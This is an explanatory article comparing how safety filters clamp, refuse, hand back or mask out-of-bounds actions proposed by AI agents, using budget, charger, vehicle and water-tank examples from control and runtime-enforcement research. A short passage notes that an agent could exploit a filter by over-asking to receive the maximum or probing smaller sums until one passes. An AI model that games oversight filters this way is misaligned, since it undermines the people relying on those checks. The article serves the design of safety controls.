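# Clamping versus rejecting out-of-bounds actions proposed by an AI agent

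## What a filter can do with an action outside its limits

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions, such as steering a drone, setting a battery's charging rate, sending an email or paying a bill. A safety filter is a separate mechanism that checks each action after the agent proposes it and before it takes effect. Robotics researchers also use the terms "shield" and "run time assurance", while developers who build on language models mostly say "guardrails". The filter lets an action within the limits through unchanged. If an action breaks a limit, the filter can change it into a permitted one, refuse it, or return the decision to the agent or a person, depending on its design.

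Suppose an account has a budget of 100 units and has already spent 60, and the agent proposes to spend 70 more. That would bring the total to 130, but the agent can spend at most 40. The numbers come from *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a filter for language-model agents that use tools. A tool is a function, such as a payment or a change to a database, that the model invokes by writing a structured request.

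### The allowed set

The allowed set contains every action that the filter would let through unchanged in the current state. In the example, it runs from 0 to 40. The set changes with the state. It ran from 0 to 100 before the account had spent anything, and it will contain only 0 after a further payment of 40.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines the set of safe actions by a function that takes a state and an action and returns 1 if it can verify the action as safe and 0 if it can't. A safe action must also leave the system in a state from which another safe action exists. A car doing 100 km/h five metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but it has no safe action left. The check may label a safe action unsafe, but it never labels an unsafe action safe. An action that fails the check is therefore not necessarily harmful, and a count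 of interventions can overstate how many harmful actions the agent proposed.

The limits on tool-using agents are often rules rather than numbers. The LeanGuard filter of Sankar and colleagues allows a call only if some rule permits that kind of action, every applicable requirement holds (for example, the customer has confirmed), no prohibition applies, and all the relevant checks ran without error. A set of allowed actions defined this way has no smooth boundary, which limits what a filter can do with an action outside it.

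### Clamping, refusing, handing back

Clamping means executing the allowed action closest to the proposed one. Its general mathematical form is projection:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \arg\min_{a' \in A(s)} \lVert a' - a_{\text{proposed}} \rVert$$

Here $A(s)$ is the allowed set in state $s$, and the formula gives the member closest to the proposal. With one number and one ceiling, this means taking the smaller of 70 and 40. With the thrusts of four rotors, a computer has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Engineers often derive the limits from a control barrier function, a function of the state that is non-negative while the system is safe. *FAITH* (2026), a paper on filters for systems with many moving parts, calls this design a minimal-intervention filter.

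Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, and Krasowski and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to define one for discrete actions. It is hard to say, for example, which permitted action is nearest to "delete the customer database". There should also be a single closest point, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the allowed set is convex, meaning that it has no dents or gaps. Finally, at least one action must satisfy the limits. Otherwise, as *FAITH* notes, projection gives no answer, not even the least harmful of the bad options.

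In the budget example, Sankar and colleagues reduce the payment from 70 to 40 only "when the task allows a smaller amount". A prepaid phone can be topped up by 40 instead of 70, but 40 will not buy a train ticket that costs 70. Their repair procedure therefore checks both that the policy permits the changed call and that the change preserves the user's intent. Plain projection checks only the first, so the nearest permitted amount may not do what the user wanted. So far, Sankar and colleagues have run the repair procedure on recorded denials and not inside a working agent.

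Refusing means not executing the proposed action and either doing nothing, which leaves the account at 60, or executing a fallback action instead. Krasowski and colleagues observe that doing nothing is usually itself one of the actions, most often the one with all its numbers set to zero. That action is fine for a bank account, but a hovering drone with zero thrust falls. Physical systems therefore tend to need a fallback, a safe action such as braking that the filter chooses from the state alone. Krasowski and colleagues call this action replacement and find two versions of it in the literature. In one, a failsafe controller or a human chooses the replacement. In the other, it is drawn at random from the allowed set. For the account, this second version would pay a random sum between 0 and 40, which no customer would want. It makes more sense in a simulator, where an agent in training benefits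 from trying many different actions.

Refusing an action is also different from stopping the agent. Computer scientists who study runtime enforcement, which means watching a program and intervening when it is about to break a rule, have long distinguished the two. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) reviews the main designs for an enforcer. A truncation automaton terminates the program just before the violation. A suppression automaton drops the offending action and lets the program continue, an insertion automaton adds actions of its own, and an edit automaton can do both. Clamping is an edit in these terms, since the filter drops the payment of 70 and inserts one of 40. These researchers also require any enforcer to be sound, meaning that its output obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't alter behaviour that already obeys the rule.

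Handing back means returning the decision to the agent, with or without a reason, or passing it to a person. The filter holds the payment and sends the agent a message that 40 units remain. The agent can then propose 40, look for a cheaper ticket, or ask the customer to raise the budget. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, the filter returns a brief explanation and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state. After a fixed number of failed proposals, the attempt ends and counts as unsuccessful. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a filter that also caps retries, but after the last one it permanently blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the whole history of the exchange. *Agentao* (2026), a framework for running language-model agents, can involve a person sooner, because its permission function can allow the call,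 prompt for confirmation or deny the call.

Handing an action back always requires one of the other responses as a fallback, because the retries may run out or the customer may not reply. It also causes a delay, which is usually acceptable for a payment, even for an hour, but not for a falling drone. In practice, handing back is hard to distinguish from refusal. A language-model agent that receives a bare "denied" may try again, and many products use the word "deny" for a response that includes a full explanation. The useful distinction is whether the system treats the matter as closed or expects another proposal for the same decision.

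### Masking

Masking acts before the agent makes its proposal, rather than after, and lets it choose only among allowed actions. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes the usual form, in which the algorithm removes the actions that are invalid in the current state of the environment before it picks one. Suppose the agent chooses between payments of 10, 40 and 70, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the payment of 70 is over the limit. The mask sets the probability of that payment to zero and rescales the other two to 0.4 and 0.6, so that they sum to one.

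A continuous range has no list of separate actions to remove, so Krasowski and colleagues propose rescaling the full range of actions to fit the allowed one. Their version requires the two ranges to share a midpoint, which 0–100 and 0–40 do not, but the same arithmetic illustrates the effect. An output of 70 would become a payment of 28, and an output of 30, already within the limit, would become 12. In effect, the agent chooses a fraction of the allowed maximum instead of a sum. Masking also requires the filter to work out a large part of the allowed set beforehand, while the other responses only require it to check one action. Krasowski and colleagues warn that if the filter can verify just a few actions, the agent has too little to explore and cannot learn properly.

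### What happens and who hears of it

People who object to a filter that "silently shrinks" an agent's action are objecting both that the executed action differs from the proposed one and that nobody was told. A designer can decide separately how the filter responds and whether it reports the response, since any of the three responses can come with or without notice.

| Response | Silent | Disclosed |
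|---|---|---|
| Clamping | The account pays 40, and the agent carries on as though it had paid 70. | The account pays 40, and the agent and the customer receive a note that the filter cut the sum from 70. |
| Refusing | The account pays nothing, and the agent gets an empty result. | The account pays nothing, and the agent learns that the payment was 30 over the limit. |
| Handing back | The customer picks a sum on a separate screen, and the agent sees only that a payment went through. | The agent receives the broken rule and the remaining balance, and the log keeps both proposals. |

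Disclosure, which the table shows as yes or no, can go to at least three places: the agent, the person in charge of it, and the record. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, describes a product that allows all three. A hook is the developer's own code, which runs when the agent is about to call a tool. It can rewrite the call, deny it or ask the user to decide. One field carries a reason to the model, another carries a message to the user, and the hook can log every call. A developer can use any of these without the others.

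An agent may also be able to detect a change that the filter doesn't report, even if the designer didn't expect it to. In one of Anthropic's examples, the hook redirects every file the agent writes into a sandbox, a closed-off folder, and automatically approves the altered call. No field is included to report the change, but the result contains the new location, so an agent can detect the change by comparing the result with its request. An agent could detect a clamped payment the same way if the receipt showed 40.

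A filter can also report a violation without intervening. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* lists what the company's software can do when a model's output fails a check. It can substitute a corrected value, return nothing, send the error message back to the model for another try, or return the output unchanged and log the failure. Something similar can happen by accident. According to Anthropic's reference for its coding agent Claude Code, a hook that crashes before a tool call normally lets the call go ahead and leaves an error notice in the transcript, unless the developer has set failures to block. The LeanGuard filter instead denies any call whose checks it cannot complete.

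### Agents that learn

When an agent learns from the consequences of its actions, a filter determines today's payment and also changes what the agent will propose later. The usual framework for this is reinforcement learning, and the terms below follow Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

At each step the agent is in a state (60 units spent and a bill of 70 pending). Its policy, a rule that maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions, proposes an action. The environment then produces a new state and a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent's goal is to maximize the return, which is the sum of all later rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor slightly below one for every step of delay. In Murphy's example, with a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

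The agent is not given the expected return of an action, so it has to estimate it. Many algorithms do this by training a second network, called the critic, alongside the policy, which is then called the actor. The critic predicts a value, the agent takes the step, and the algorithm moves the prediction towards the reward received plus the discounted prediction for the next state.

The policy improves by the policy gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust its internal parameters $\theta$ so that the expected return $J$ rises. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ that outputs one definite action, Markgraf and colleagues give it as

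$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a q(s,a)\right]$$

The first factor is how the proposed action changes when the parameters change. The second is the slope of the critic's estimate $q$ with respect to the action, which shows whether spending slightly more would raise or lower the estimate. Where that slope is zero, the product is zero and does not move the policy in either direction.

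A filter that is present during training affects all of these quantities, since the reward and the next state come from the executed action. The learning algorithm also needs a rule for which action to store with the reward. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options, which apply when, for example, the agent proposed 70 and the account paid 40. The algorithm can store the reward with 70, store it with 70 after subtracting an intervention penalty (an amount the agent loses whenever the filter steps in), store it with 40, or keep both of the last two entries. Markgraf and colleagues add that the filter can be treated as part of the environment, so that the agent learns to act in a world where asking for 70 yields 40, or as the last stage of the policy, so that the gradient passes through the filter's computation.

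A filter that an operator adds only at deployment doesn't raise these training issues, because the policy is already fixed. The open question is how well the agent performs with a filter that was absent from its training. Language-model agents mostly work in this second setting. Their parameters stay fixed during a task, but they can read an error message and write a different call, a form of adaptation that a fixed drone controller lacks. Applying evidence about training to these agents, or vice versa, therefore requires a separate argument.

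### What to compare

The responses can be compared on safety, learning and task completion. Clamping, refusing and handing back all keep the account at or below 100 as long as the filter is correct, so they differ in safety through side effects that the limit doesn't cover, such as a part-payment on a ticket. Learning is whether the agent comes to propose 40 by itself or keeps proposing 70 indefinitely. Task completion is whether the bill gets paid, and after how many attempts.

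A less familiar worry is that an agent can exploit the limit. It can ask for far too much every time and reliably receive the maximum if the filter clamps, or try smaller and smaller sums until one goes through if the filter rejects. The last worry is who is accountable for the payment of 40. The agent asked for 70, the customer may have asked for a ticket, and neither of them specified 40.

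## The case for clamping to the nearest allowed action

The fullest argument for clamping comes from control engineers, whose machines keep moving whether or not anyone sends a command. They argue that an agent's proposal usually contains useful information about the task, so a filter should change it as little as possible. The machine should also keep doing its job while the filter is active. The safety guarantee should hold for any proposal, so that replacing the agent doesn't invalidate it.

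Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, present a filter that turns a system with limits into one that is safe by construction. A developer can then attach any reinforcement learning algorithm to it without modification. They add that a filter is generally easier to build than a good agent, just as keeping a car on the road is easier than driving it well. The same filter could also correct a student driver's actions. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a motorsport filter that changes a human driver's actions as little as possible and needs no explicit model of the driver's intentions.

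### From clipping to projection

Clamping a single number, as in the budget example, means clipping it to the nearest end of its range. If an action has several numbers, each with its own range, the filter can clip them one at a time.

Clamping each number separately stops working when a limit applies to the numbers combined. Suppose two vehicle chargers share a cable that carries 100 kW, and the agent proposes 70 kW for the first and 50 kW for the second. Each is allowed on its own, but the total is 20 kW over the limit. Many pairs would satisfy the limit, including 0 and 0. Projection selects the pair closest to the proposal, which is 60 and 40.

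Control engineers write $u$ for the action. For a single limit of the form $a^\top u \ge b$, the closest allowed action is

$$u^* = u + \max(0,\; b - a^\top u)\,\frac{a}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

The vector $a$ holds one weight for each number in the action, $a^\top u$ is the weighted sum, and $b - a^\top u$ is the shortfall. If there is no shortfall, the maximum is zero and the proposal goes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter moves the action along $a$, the direction in which the weighted sum rises fastest, until the sum reaches $b$. Adding movement perpendicular to $a$ would make the change larger without reducing the shortfall. In the charger example, "at most 100 in total" becomes $-u_1 - u_2 \ge -100$, so $a = (-1, -1)$ and $b = -100$. The proposal gives $-120$, which is 20 short. Dividing 20 by $\lVert a \rVert^2 = 2$ gives 10, so the filter takes 10 off each charger.

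When there are many limits, the nearest allowed action depends on which of them it touches, and a filter normally runs a numerical solver at every step to find it. This is awkward in an aircraft, where engineers would have to certify the solver for every flight situation, and takes a lot of computation in training, where thousands of simulated agents each need an action at every step. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for each combination of limits, along with a quick test of whether the last combination still applies. In a simulation of three quadrotors among 16 obstacles, with 72 limits in all, the filter needed the solver at only 112 of 2,000 steps and ran 6.74 times faster on average than one that called it every time.

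### From a limit on the state to a limit on the action

The designer of a vehicle usually starts from a limit on where it may be, while the filter needs a limit on what it may do next. A control barrier function $h(x)$, which is non-negative while the state $x$ is safe, supplies the translation. Let $\dot h$ be its rate of change. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require every executed action to satisfy

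$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. While $h$ is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so $h$ never becomes negative. Some earlier versions required that $h$ never fall at all, which would forbid a vehicle 10 m from a line from getting any closer to it.

In many machines, the action enters the equations of motion linearly: $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $f$ describes what the machine does by itself and $g$ describes what the action adds. The condition is then a linear limit on $u$, and the filter solves

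$$u^* = \arg\min_{u}\; \lVert u - u_{\text{proposed}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

This is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared quantity under linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly. When there is only one barrier function, the earlier formula gives the answer directly, with $a = g(x)^\top \nabla h(x)$ and $b = -\nabla h(x)^\top f(x) - \alpha(h(x))$.

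Ames and colleagues built performance goals into the same program as soft constraints and kept safety as a hard one. In one of their examples, adaptive cruise control, the driver may want to go faster than the car in front. The program then relaxes the speed goal to keep a safe distance.

### A vehicle approaching a line

Suppose a vehicle is 10 m from a line it must not cross, and its agent sets the speed directly. Driving towards the line at speed $u$ shrinks the gap $h$ at that rate, so $\dot h = -u$. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that engineers often choose a linear $\alpha$. With $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, the condition limits the speed to at most 0.5 times the gap.

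At 10 m the cap is 5 m/s, so a proposed 8 m/s becomes 5 m/s. At 4 m the cap is 2 m/s. If the agent keeps proposing 8 m/s, the vehicle covers the first 6 m in about 1.8 seconds, and after 10 seconds it is 7 cm from the line, still on the right side. A proposal of 80 m/s would have had exactly the same result. (This is action aliasing, which matters when the agent is learning.)

A filter that applied the same rule but rejected the action and stopped the vehicle would leave it at 10 m. If the agent kept proposing 8 m/s, the filter would keep rejecting it, and the vehicle would never move.

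The comparison depends on the rule, though, and a filter that rejects actions can use a less cautious one. Suppose it checks every tenth of a second whether the vehicle would cross the line before the next check. It would allow 8 m/s for 1.2 seconds, then stop the vehicle 0.4 m from the line, when the clamped vehicle would still have 5.5 m to go. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, accept that switching to a fallback only at the boundary is the least restrictive method in principle. They object that it can make the controls chatter, or flip rapidly between the agent's action and the fallback, when the agent keeps heading for the boundary. Clamping with a barrier function gives a smooth correction instead.

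A designer can also make clamping less cautious. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter in which one parameter sets how aggressively it intervenes. In the vehicle example, that parameter is the factor of 0.5. With a factor of 2, the filter would allow 8 m/s until the gap shrank to 4 m.

A higher factor requires more frequent checks, because a digital filter holds each action until the next check. Even with the factor at 0.5, a vehicle that held 5 m/s for three seconds would travel 15 m and cross the line. Engineers therefore also use a discrete-time version of the condition, $h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)h(x_k)$, which lets the gap shrink by at most a fraction $\gamma$ from one check to the next.

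### Finding a barrier function that works

The example was easy because the vehicle could change its speed instantly. If its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s every second, it needs 90 m to stop from 30 m/s, but the rule still allows that speed 60 m from the line. The gap is no longer a valid barrier function because it doesn't depend on the vehicle's current speed.

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) write in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that the main difficulty with barrier functions is finding one that remains valid when the machine's motors and brakes have limits. Krasowski and colleagues add that moving obstacles make this harder. For a system with few state variables and known equations, Wang and colleagues recommend computing the largest safe set numerically. The computation required grows steeply with the number of variables, so they recommend learned approximations for larger systems.

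Predictive filters check at every step that a safe continuation exists, rather than relying on a ready-made barrier function. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's design, the filter searches for a short sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. The sequence must respect every limit and end in a state already known to be safe, such as standing still. The filter executes the first action and then searches again. Because the model of the system is uncertain, the filter plans with a margin around the predicted path that widens with time and contains the true path with a chosen probability.

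Suppose the vehicle with limited brakes is doing 10 m/s, 12 m from the line, and the agent proposes to hold that speed for the next half second. That would leave 7 m, but stopping takes 10 m, so the vehicle could no longer stop before the line. The smallest change that avoids this is to brake at about 2.85 m/s² for the half second. Full braking afterwards then stops the vehicle right at the line. The filter has still clamped the action, but it found the limit by planning ahead.

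Another reply keeps the barrier function but defines it through a fallback controller. A state counts as safe if the controller would bring the system from there to a small region that engineers have already verified. The fallback action is then always allowed, so the allowed set is never empty. A poor fallback makes the safe region needlessly small, so Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train the fallback by reinforcement learning to reach the verified region quickly, and then train the agent through a projection onto the resulting allowed set. On a lane-keeping task and an aerobatic quadrotor manoeuvre with 10 state variables, their agents were safe in every run and outperformed every method they were compared with. The safety guarantee assumes that the equations of motion are known exactly.

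Kim and colleagues point out that a filter that judges an action by its fallback may change the action because the fallback would fail, even though the agent's own course would have been safe. For example, a car can safely drive steadily over a railway crossing but can't safely brake halfway, so a filter whose only fallback is braking would keep the car from crossing. Gatekeeper, one of the designs they review, reduces the problem by searching for the latest moment at which switching to the fallback would still work. For the car, that moment may come after the crossing.

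### When no allowed action exists

If a car must keep its distance from both a braking lorry ahead and a van close behind, the filter may have no allowed action to project onto. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicts like this between safety limits and the limits of the machine. For systems described by linear equations, it gives tests that an engineer can run in advance to establish that the quadratic program will have a solution throughout a given region.

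The filter needs a rule for what to do if the program fails during operation. The predictive filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger relies on its last successful search. When it can't find a new full-length plan, it looks for a shorter one that reaches the safe set by the time the old plan would have. The remainder of the old plan always meets this requirement if the model is right. Once the system reaches the safe set, a simple controller keeps it there.

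A second method is to soften the limits. Mestres and colleagues did this in a simulation of an aircraft's roll and yaw by adding slack variables, which let the program exceed a limit in exchange for a penalty. The program then always returns an action, but the barrier condition and its guarantee don't hold while the slack is above zero. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, use softened limits more carefully, as a way to recover when small errors in the model make a predictive filter fail. Their second program always has a solution, and its actions steer the system back towards the states where the original program works.

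Clamping therefore guarantees safety for any proposed action only under certain conditions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists up-to-date estimates of the state with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can perform, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. When the filter uses the fallback, it is no longer clamping, because the executed action no longer depends on the proposed one.

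### Small corrections that lead to large ones

Clamping minimises the change to the agent's action at each step, but not necessarily the total change over many steps. Suppose an agent flies a drone straight at a pillar. While the pillar is far away, every proposed action is allowed and the filter does nothing. Close to the pillar, the filter has to make large changes for several steps in a row. A slight turn at the start would have avoided most of them.

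Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, measured the difference in a simulated quadrotor flight past two spherical obstacles. They defined intervention effort as the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, summed over 90 steps, and trained a neural network to estimate the remaining effort from any state. Their filter penalizes actions that raise the expected future effort too much, but it keeps the barrier condition as a hard limit, so a bad estimate can make the flight less efficient but not less safe.

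| Filter | Mean total effort, 100 test starts | Mean computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 ms |
| Filter with learned estimate | 101.3 | 3.31 ms |
| Filter that plans 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 24.97 ms |

All three filters kept the quadrotor safe and brought it to its goal from every start. The learned estimate halved the effort, and the full planner reduced it further but needed about eight times as much computation. In one flight that Autenrieb and colleagues describe in detail, the ordinary filter passed within 6 cm of an obstacle and the new one kept about 22 cm away.

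The gain has drawbacks besides the extra computing time. In that flight, the new filter changed the agent's first proposal even though it was allowed. This breaks the transparency requirement of runtime enforcement and would make the intervention harder for an operator to explain. The network also learned the future effort for one fixed agent and one arrangement of obstacles, so a new agent would need a new network.

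### Getting stuck at the limit

A clamped system sometimes stops in the wrong place, even though part of the case for clamping was that it keeps the system moving. Suppose a vehicle is heading for a target 5 m ahead, with a round obstacle of radius 2 m directly in the way. The agent proposes to drive straight at the target. At the obstacle's edge, the filter removes the part of the motion that points into the obstacle, which is all of it. The vehicle stops, and it stays there because the agent keeps proposing the same action.

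If the resting point is unstable, any small disturbance frees the vehicle. Suppose the agent proposes 1 m/s for every metre of distance to the target, both forwards and sideways. When the vehicle is 1 cm off centre, the agent proposes 5 m/s forwards, and the curve of the obstacle deflects the vehicle outwards at 2.5 cm/s. The agent's sideways correction pulls it back at only 1 cm/s, so the vehicle slides off and drives round the obstacle. But if the agent corrects sideways errors three times as strongly, the pull back is 3 cm/s and the vehicle returns to the resting point. Without a filter or an obstacle, both agents would reach the target from anywhere.

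*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) gives the general theory of these resting points and of filtered systems that circle forever or drift away without bound. None of these behaviors violates the safety limit, so a test that only counts violations would not detect them.

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) reply in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that training can remove most of the trouble. They train the agent and the filter together, adjusting how strongly the agent responds to each error, how early the filter intervenes, and how the filter weighs changes to different parts of the action. Training simulates the filtered system from 512 random starts at a time and penalises paths that stay far from the target. In a course with five elliptical obstacles, the untrained system had three stable resting points and one unstable one.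 After training, all the remaining resting points were unstable, and the vehicle reached the target from every sampled start.

Training always leaves one unstable resting point around a single obstacle. A filter whose output varies continuously with position sends some vehicles left and others right, so from some starting point in between, a vehicle goes neither way. This matters little in practice because noise will dislodge the vehicle.

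The larger limitation is that Chen and colleagues work with linear equations of motion and redesign the agent to suit the filter. With their result, as with the learned estimate of future effort, a clamping filter can guarantee safety for any agent, provided the model is right. Whether the agent also gets its job done depends on how well it fits the filter, and a developer who swaps in a new agent has to check that again.

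### What counts as nearest

All of these methods depend on a measure of distance between actions, which the designer has to choose. In the charger example, the ordinary distance took 10 kW from each charger. If the second charger serves an ambulance, the designer can give squared changes to its power four times the weight, and the nearest allowed pair becomes 54 and 46 kW instead of 60 and 40. Both pairs stay within the cable's limit, so the safety condition doesn't favour either.

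The filter can also take the task into account when it chooses a replacement action, and Autenrieb and colleagues mention two methods from other researchers that do this. One ignores distance and selects the allowed action with the best learned value for the task. The other still selects the nearest allowed action but weights the distance by the curvature of that value, so that the filter avoids the changes that would hurt the task most. Both need a numerical measure of success, which developers can usually write down for a drone but often can't for an office assistant.

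Sometimes no weighting helps, because doing part of the action is worse than doing none of it. If a robot proposes to tighten a bolt to 50 newton metres and its filter cuts this to 30, the joint looks finished but may work loose. The part-payment on a train ticket fails in the same way.

Distance is even harder to define for language. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes extending safety filters to generative AI and describes a hypothetical conversation in which the filter changes an AI's advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. The correction is small and the advice still serves its purpose. But the number of words changed is a poor measure of distance, since deleting the word "not" is a smaller edit and reverses the meaning. Developers who repair a language model's tool calls have the same problem, so some check the user's intent separately.

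The argument for clamping depends on the nearest allowed action also being close to what the agent or the user wanted. This is often true for speed, thrust and charging power, because reducing them slightly usually achieves slightly less of the same result. For other actions, a designer has to show that the nearest allowed action still serves the purpose of the proposed one before treating a small change as a reason to clamp.

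## The case for refusing the action

Some actions are only worth doing in full. If the filter in the budget example cuts the payment for a train ticket from 70 to 40, the customer has no ticket and can no longer afford a coach. If the filter refuses the payment, the customer can still take the coach.

Carrying out part of an action can be harmful even when the recipient accepts it. A creditor will usually take 40 units towards a debt of 70, but if a late fee applies until the customer pays the whole debt, the customer still incurs the fee and now has an empty account. Deleting half the files of a database leaves files that take up space but no longer open. Shortening a command can even enlarge its effect. If a length limit cuts the path `/data/old/tmp` to nine characters, a command to delete one temporary folder becomes a command to delete `/data/old` and everything in it.

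Database engineers call the underlying requirement atomicity, which means that either the whole transaction takes effect or none of it does. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) shows how a filter can enforce it in a toy market where an agent takes apples and pays for them. When the agent takes ten apples, the filter holds the action back. If the agent then pays for ten, the filter releases both actions together. If the agent does anything else, such as paying for six, the filter issues a warning and aborts the sale rather than reducing it to six apples.

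Refusing actions one at a time doesn't guarantee this result, though. Suppose an agent moves money between two accounts with a withdrawal followed by a deposit, and the filter allows the withdrawal but refuses the deposit. The money is now in neither account, which is the sort of half-finished result that refusing should prevent. The filter can avoid this by holding the withdrawal until it has checked the deposit, but some actions can't wait. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, give the example of an email. A filter can't pretend to send it, wait to see what the agent does with the reply, and then decide whether to actually send it.

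### A check that is easier to get right

Any filter has to decide whether an action is allowed, but one that corrects actions instead of refusing them must also construct a replacement, and a mistake in doing so can cause harm too. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses the example of sorting a list to show how much a yes-or-no check can achieve.

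Engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. The system runs the fast program and checks that the output is in order, which takes a single pass. If the output is late or out of order, the system discards it and runs the slow program. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange items but not add, change or delete them. The final list is always correct, even if a person replaces the fast program, and engineers don't have to work out how to repair a badly sorted one.

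Correcting an action also takes a longer specification than refusing it. Soundness and transparency, the usual requirements in runtime enforcement, allow the filter to replace a violation with anything that obeys the rule. A filter that replaced every forbidden payment with a one-unit donation to charity could satisfy both. Taleb (2023) notes that later research therefore suggested also limiting how a filter may change invalid behaviour. Without such limits, almost any rule can be enforced, but not necessarily in a useful way.

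A filter that refuses can also fail closed, meaning it blocks whatever it can't evaluate. A clamping filter has to refuse such proposals too, because it can't tell which allowed action is closest. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a filter that fails closed as an automaton with a set of permitted steps for each state. If the program's next step matches none of them, the automaton stops the program.

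The protection this gives depends on how the designer describes the permitted steps. Under one of Schneider's rules, once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except serve that customer, so the filter blocks any step it doesn't recognise as service. Under another, a program may not send messages after it has read a file, so the filter permits any step it doesn't recognise as sending. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that the designer has to find them all.

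Failing closed also blocks harmless actions, and a safety test that only counts violations won't show this. As Schneider observes, tightening a rule never causes a violation of the original one, even if the tighter rule permits nothing. A filter that blocks everything would therefore pass the test.

### What stopping a program can enforce

Schneider asked which rules a filter can enforce if it watches a program step by step and can only stop it. The answer is that the rule must be a safety property, meaning a rule that some bad thing never happens. Let $P$ be the set of all action sequences that obey the rule. It is a safety property if, for every sequence $\sigma$ that breaks it,

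$$\exists i\;\; \forall \tau:\quad \sigma_{1 \ldots i}\,\tau \notin P$$

For some $i$, no continuation $\tau$ can repair the first $i$ actions of the violating sequence. The budget limit is a safety property if refunds don't count, because once the account has spent 130 units, no later action can bring the total back to 100. The filter has to stop the program before that point.

"The customer eventually gets what they paid for" is not a safety property. A late delivery could still arrive, so there is no moment at which the filter should step in. In Schneider's market, the filter can block everything a paid seller tries to do except serve the customer, but it can't make the seller serve them.

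Ligatti and colleagues then found that a filter that can also drop and insert actions can't enforce any more properties than one that can only stop the program. This holds if the program may attempt any sequence of actions and the filter has to release each valid action before it considers the next. Under those conditions, filters that stop, drop, insert or do all three can enforce exactly the safety properties. Clamping therefore can't enforce any limit that stopping the program couldn't, so its advantage has to come from the work that gets done within the limit.

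The extra powers matter when the filter may delay or change actions as long as the result means the same:

| Rule | Why stopping at once is wrong | What the filter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Users must log in with authentication. | A proper login may follow an unauthenticated one. | Drop the unauthenticated login and wait. |
| Cable-car passengers must show a ticket, before or after boarding. | A passenger who has just boarded may still show one. | Insert the showing of a ticket, since showing it twice does no harm. |
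| An agent that takes apples must pay for them. | The payment may come next. | Hold the apples back and release them with the payment. |

A filter with all these powers can enforce any rule on programs that eventually end, by holding back every action until the sequence so far is valid.

All of this assumes that events stop when the program does. Schneider gives a counterexample, a rule that nobody may have to wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but a filter can't enforce it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. Stopping would work if the limit were measured in program steps instead of seconds. Time also keeps passing for a hovering drone, which is why its filter needs a fallback action.

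### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute such a filter before the agent takes its first action. Its example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve, and each new setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The valve can only be open or closed, so a command to open it can't be scaled down.

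The designer writes these rules in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true now, next or always, and software turns them into an automaton. The designer also supplies a rough model of the tank, which includes the possible flows but not their probabilities. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open.

The software combines the two into a game, which has 602 states for the tank. On each turn the environment picks the next water level, within what the model allows, and the system picks a valve setting. The system loses if it breaks a rule. The algorithm finds the states from which the system can always avoid losing. It starts with every state that obeys the rules and removes those from which the environment could force a loss on the next turn. It repeats this until no more can be removed. The remaining states are the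 winning region, and the shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to one of them.

The shield for the tank refuses to open the valve above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 could fill the tank to 100. The water level is still safe at 94, and enough water might flow out to keep it safe, but that outflow isn't guaranteed.

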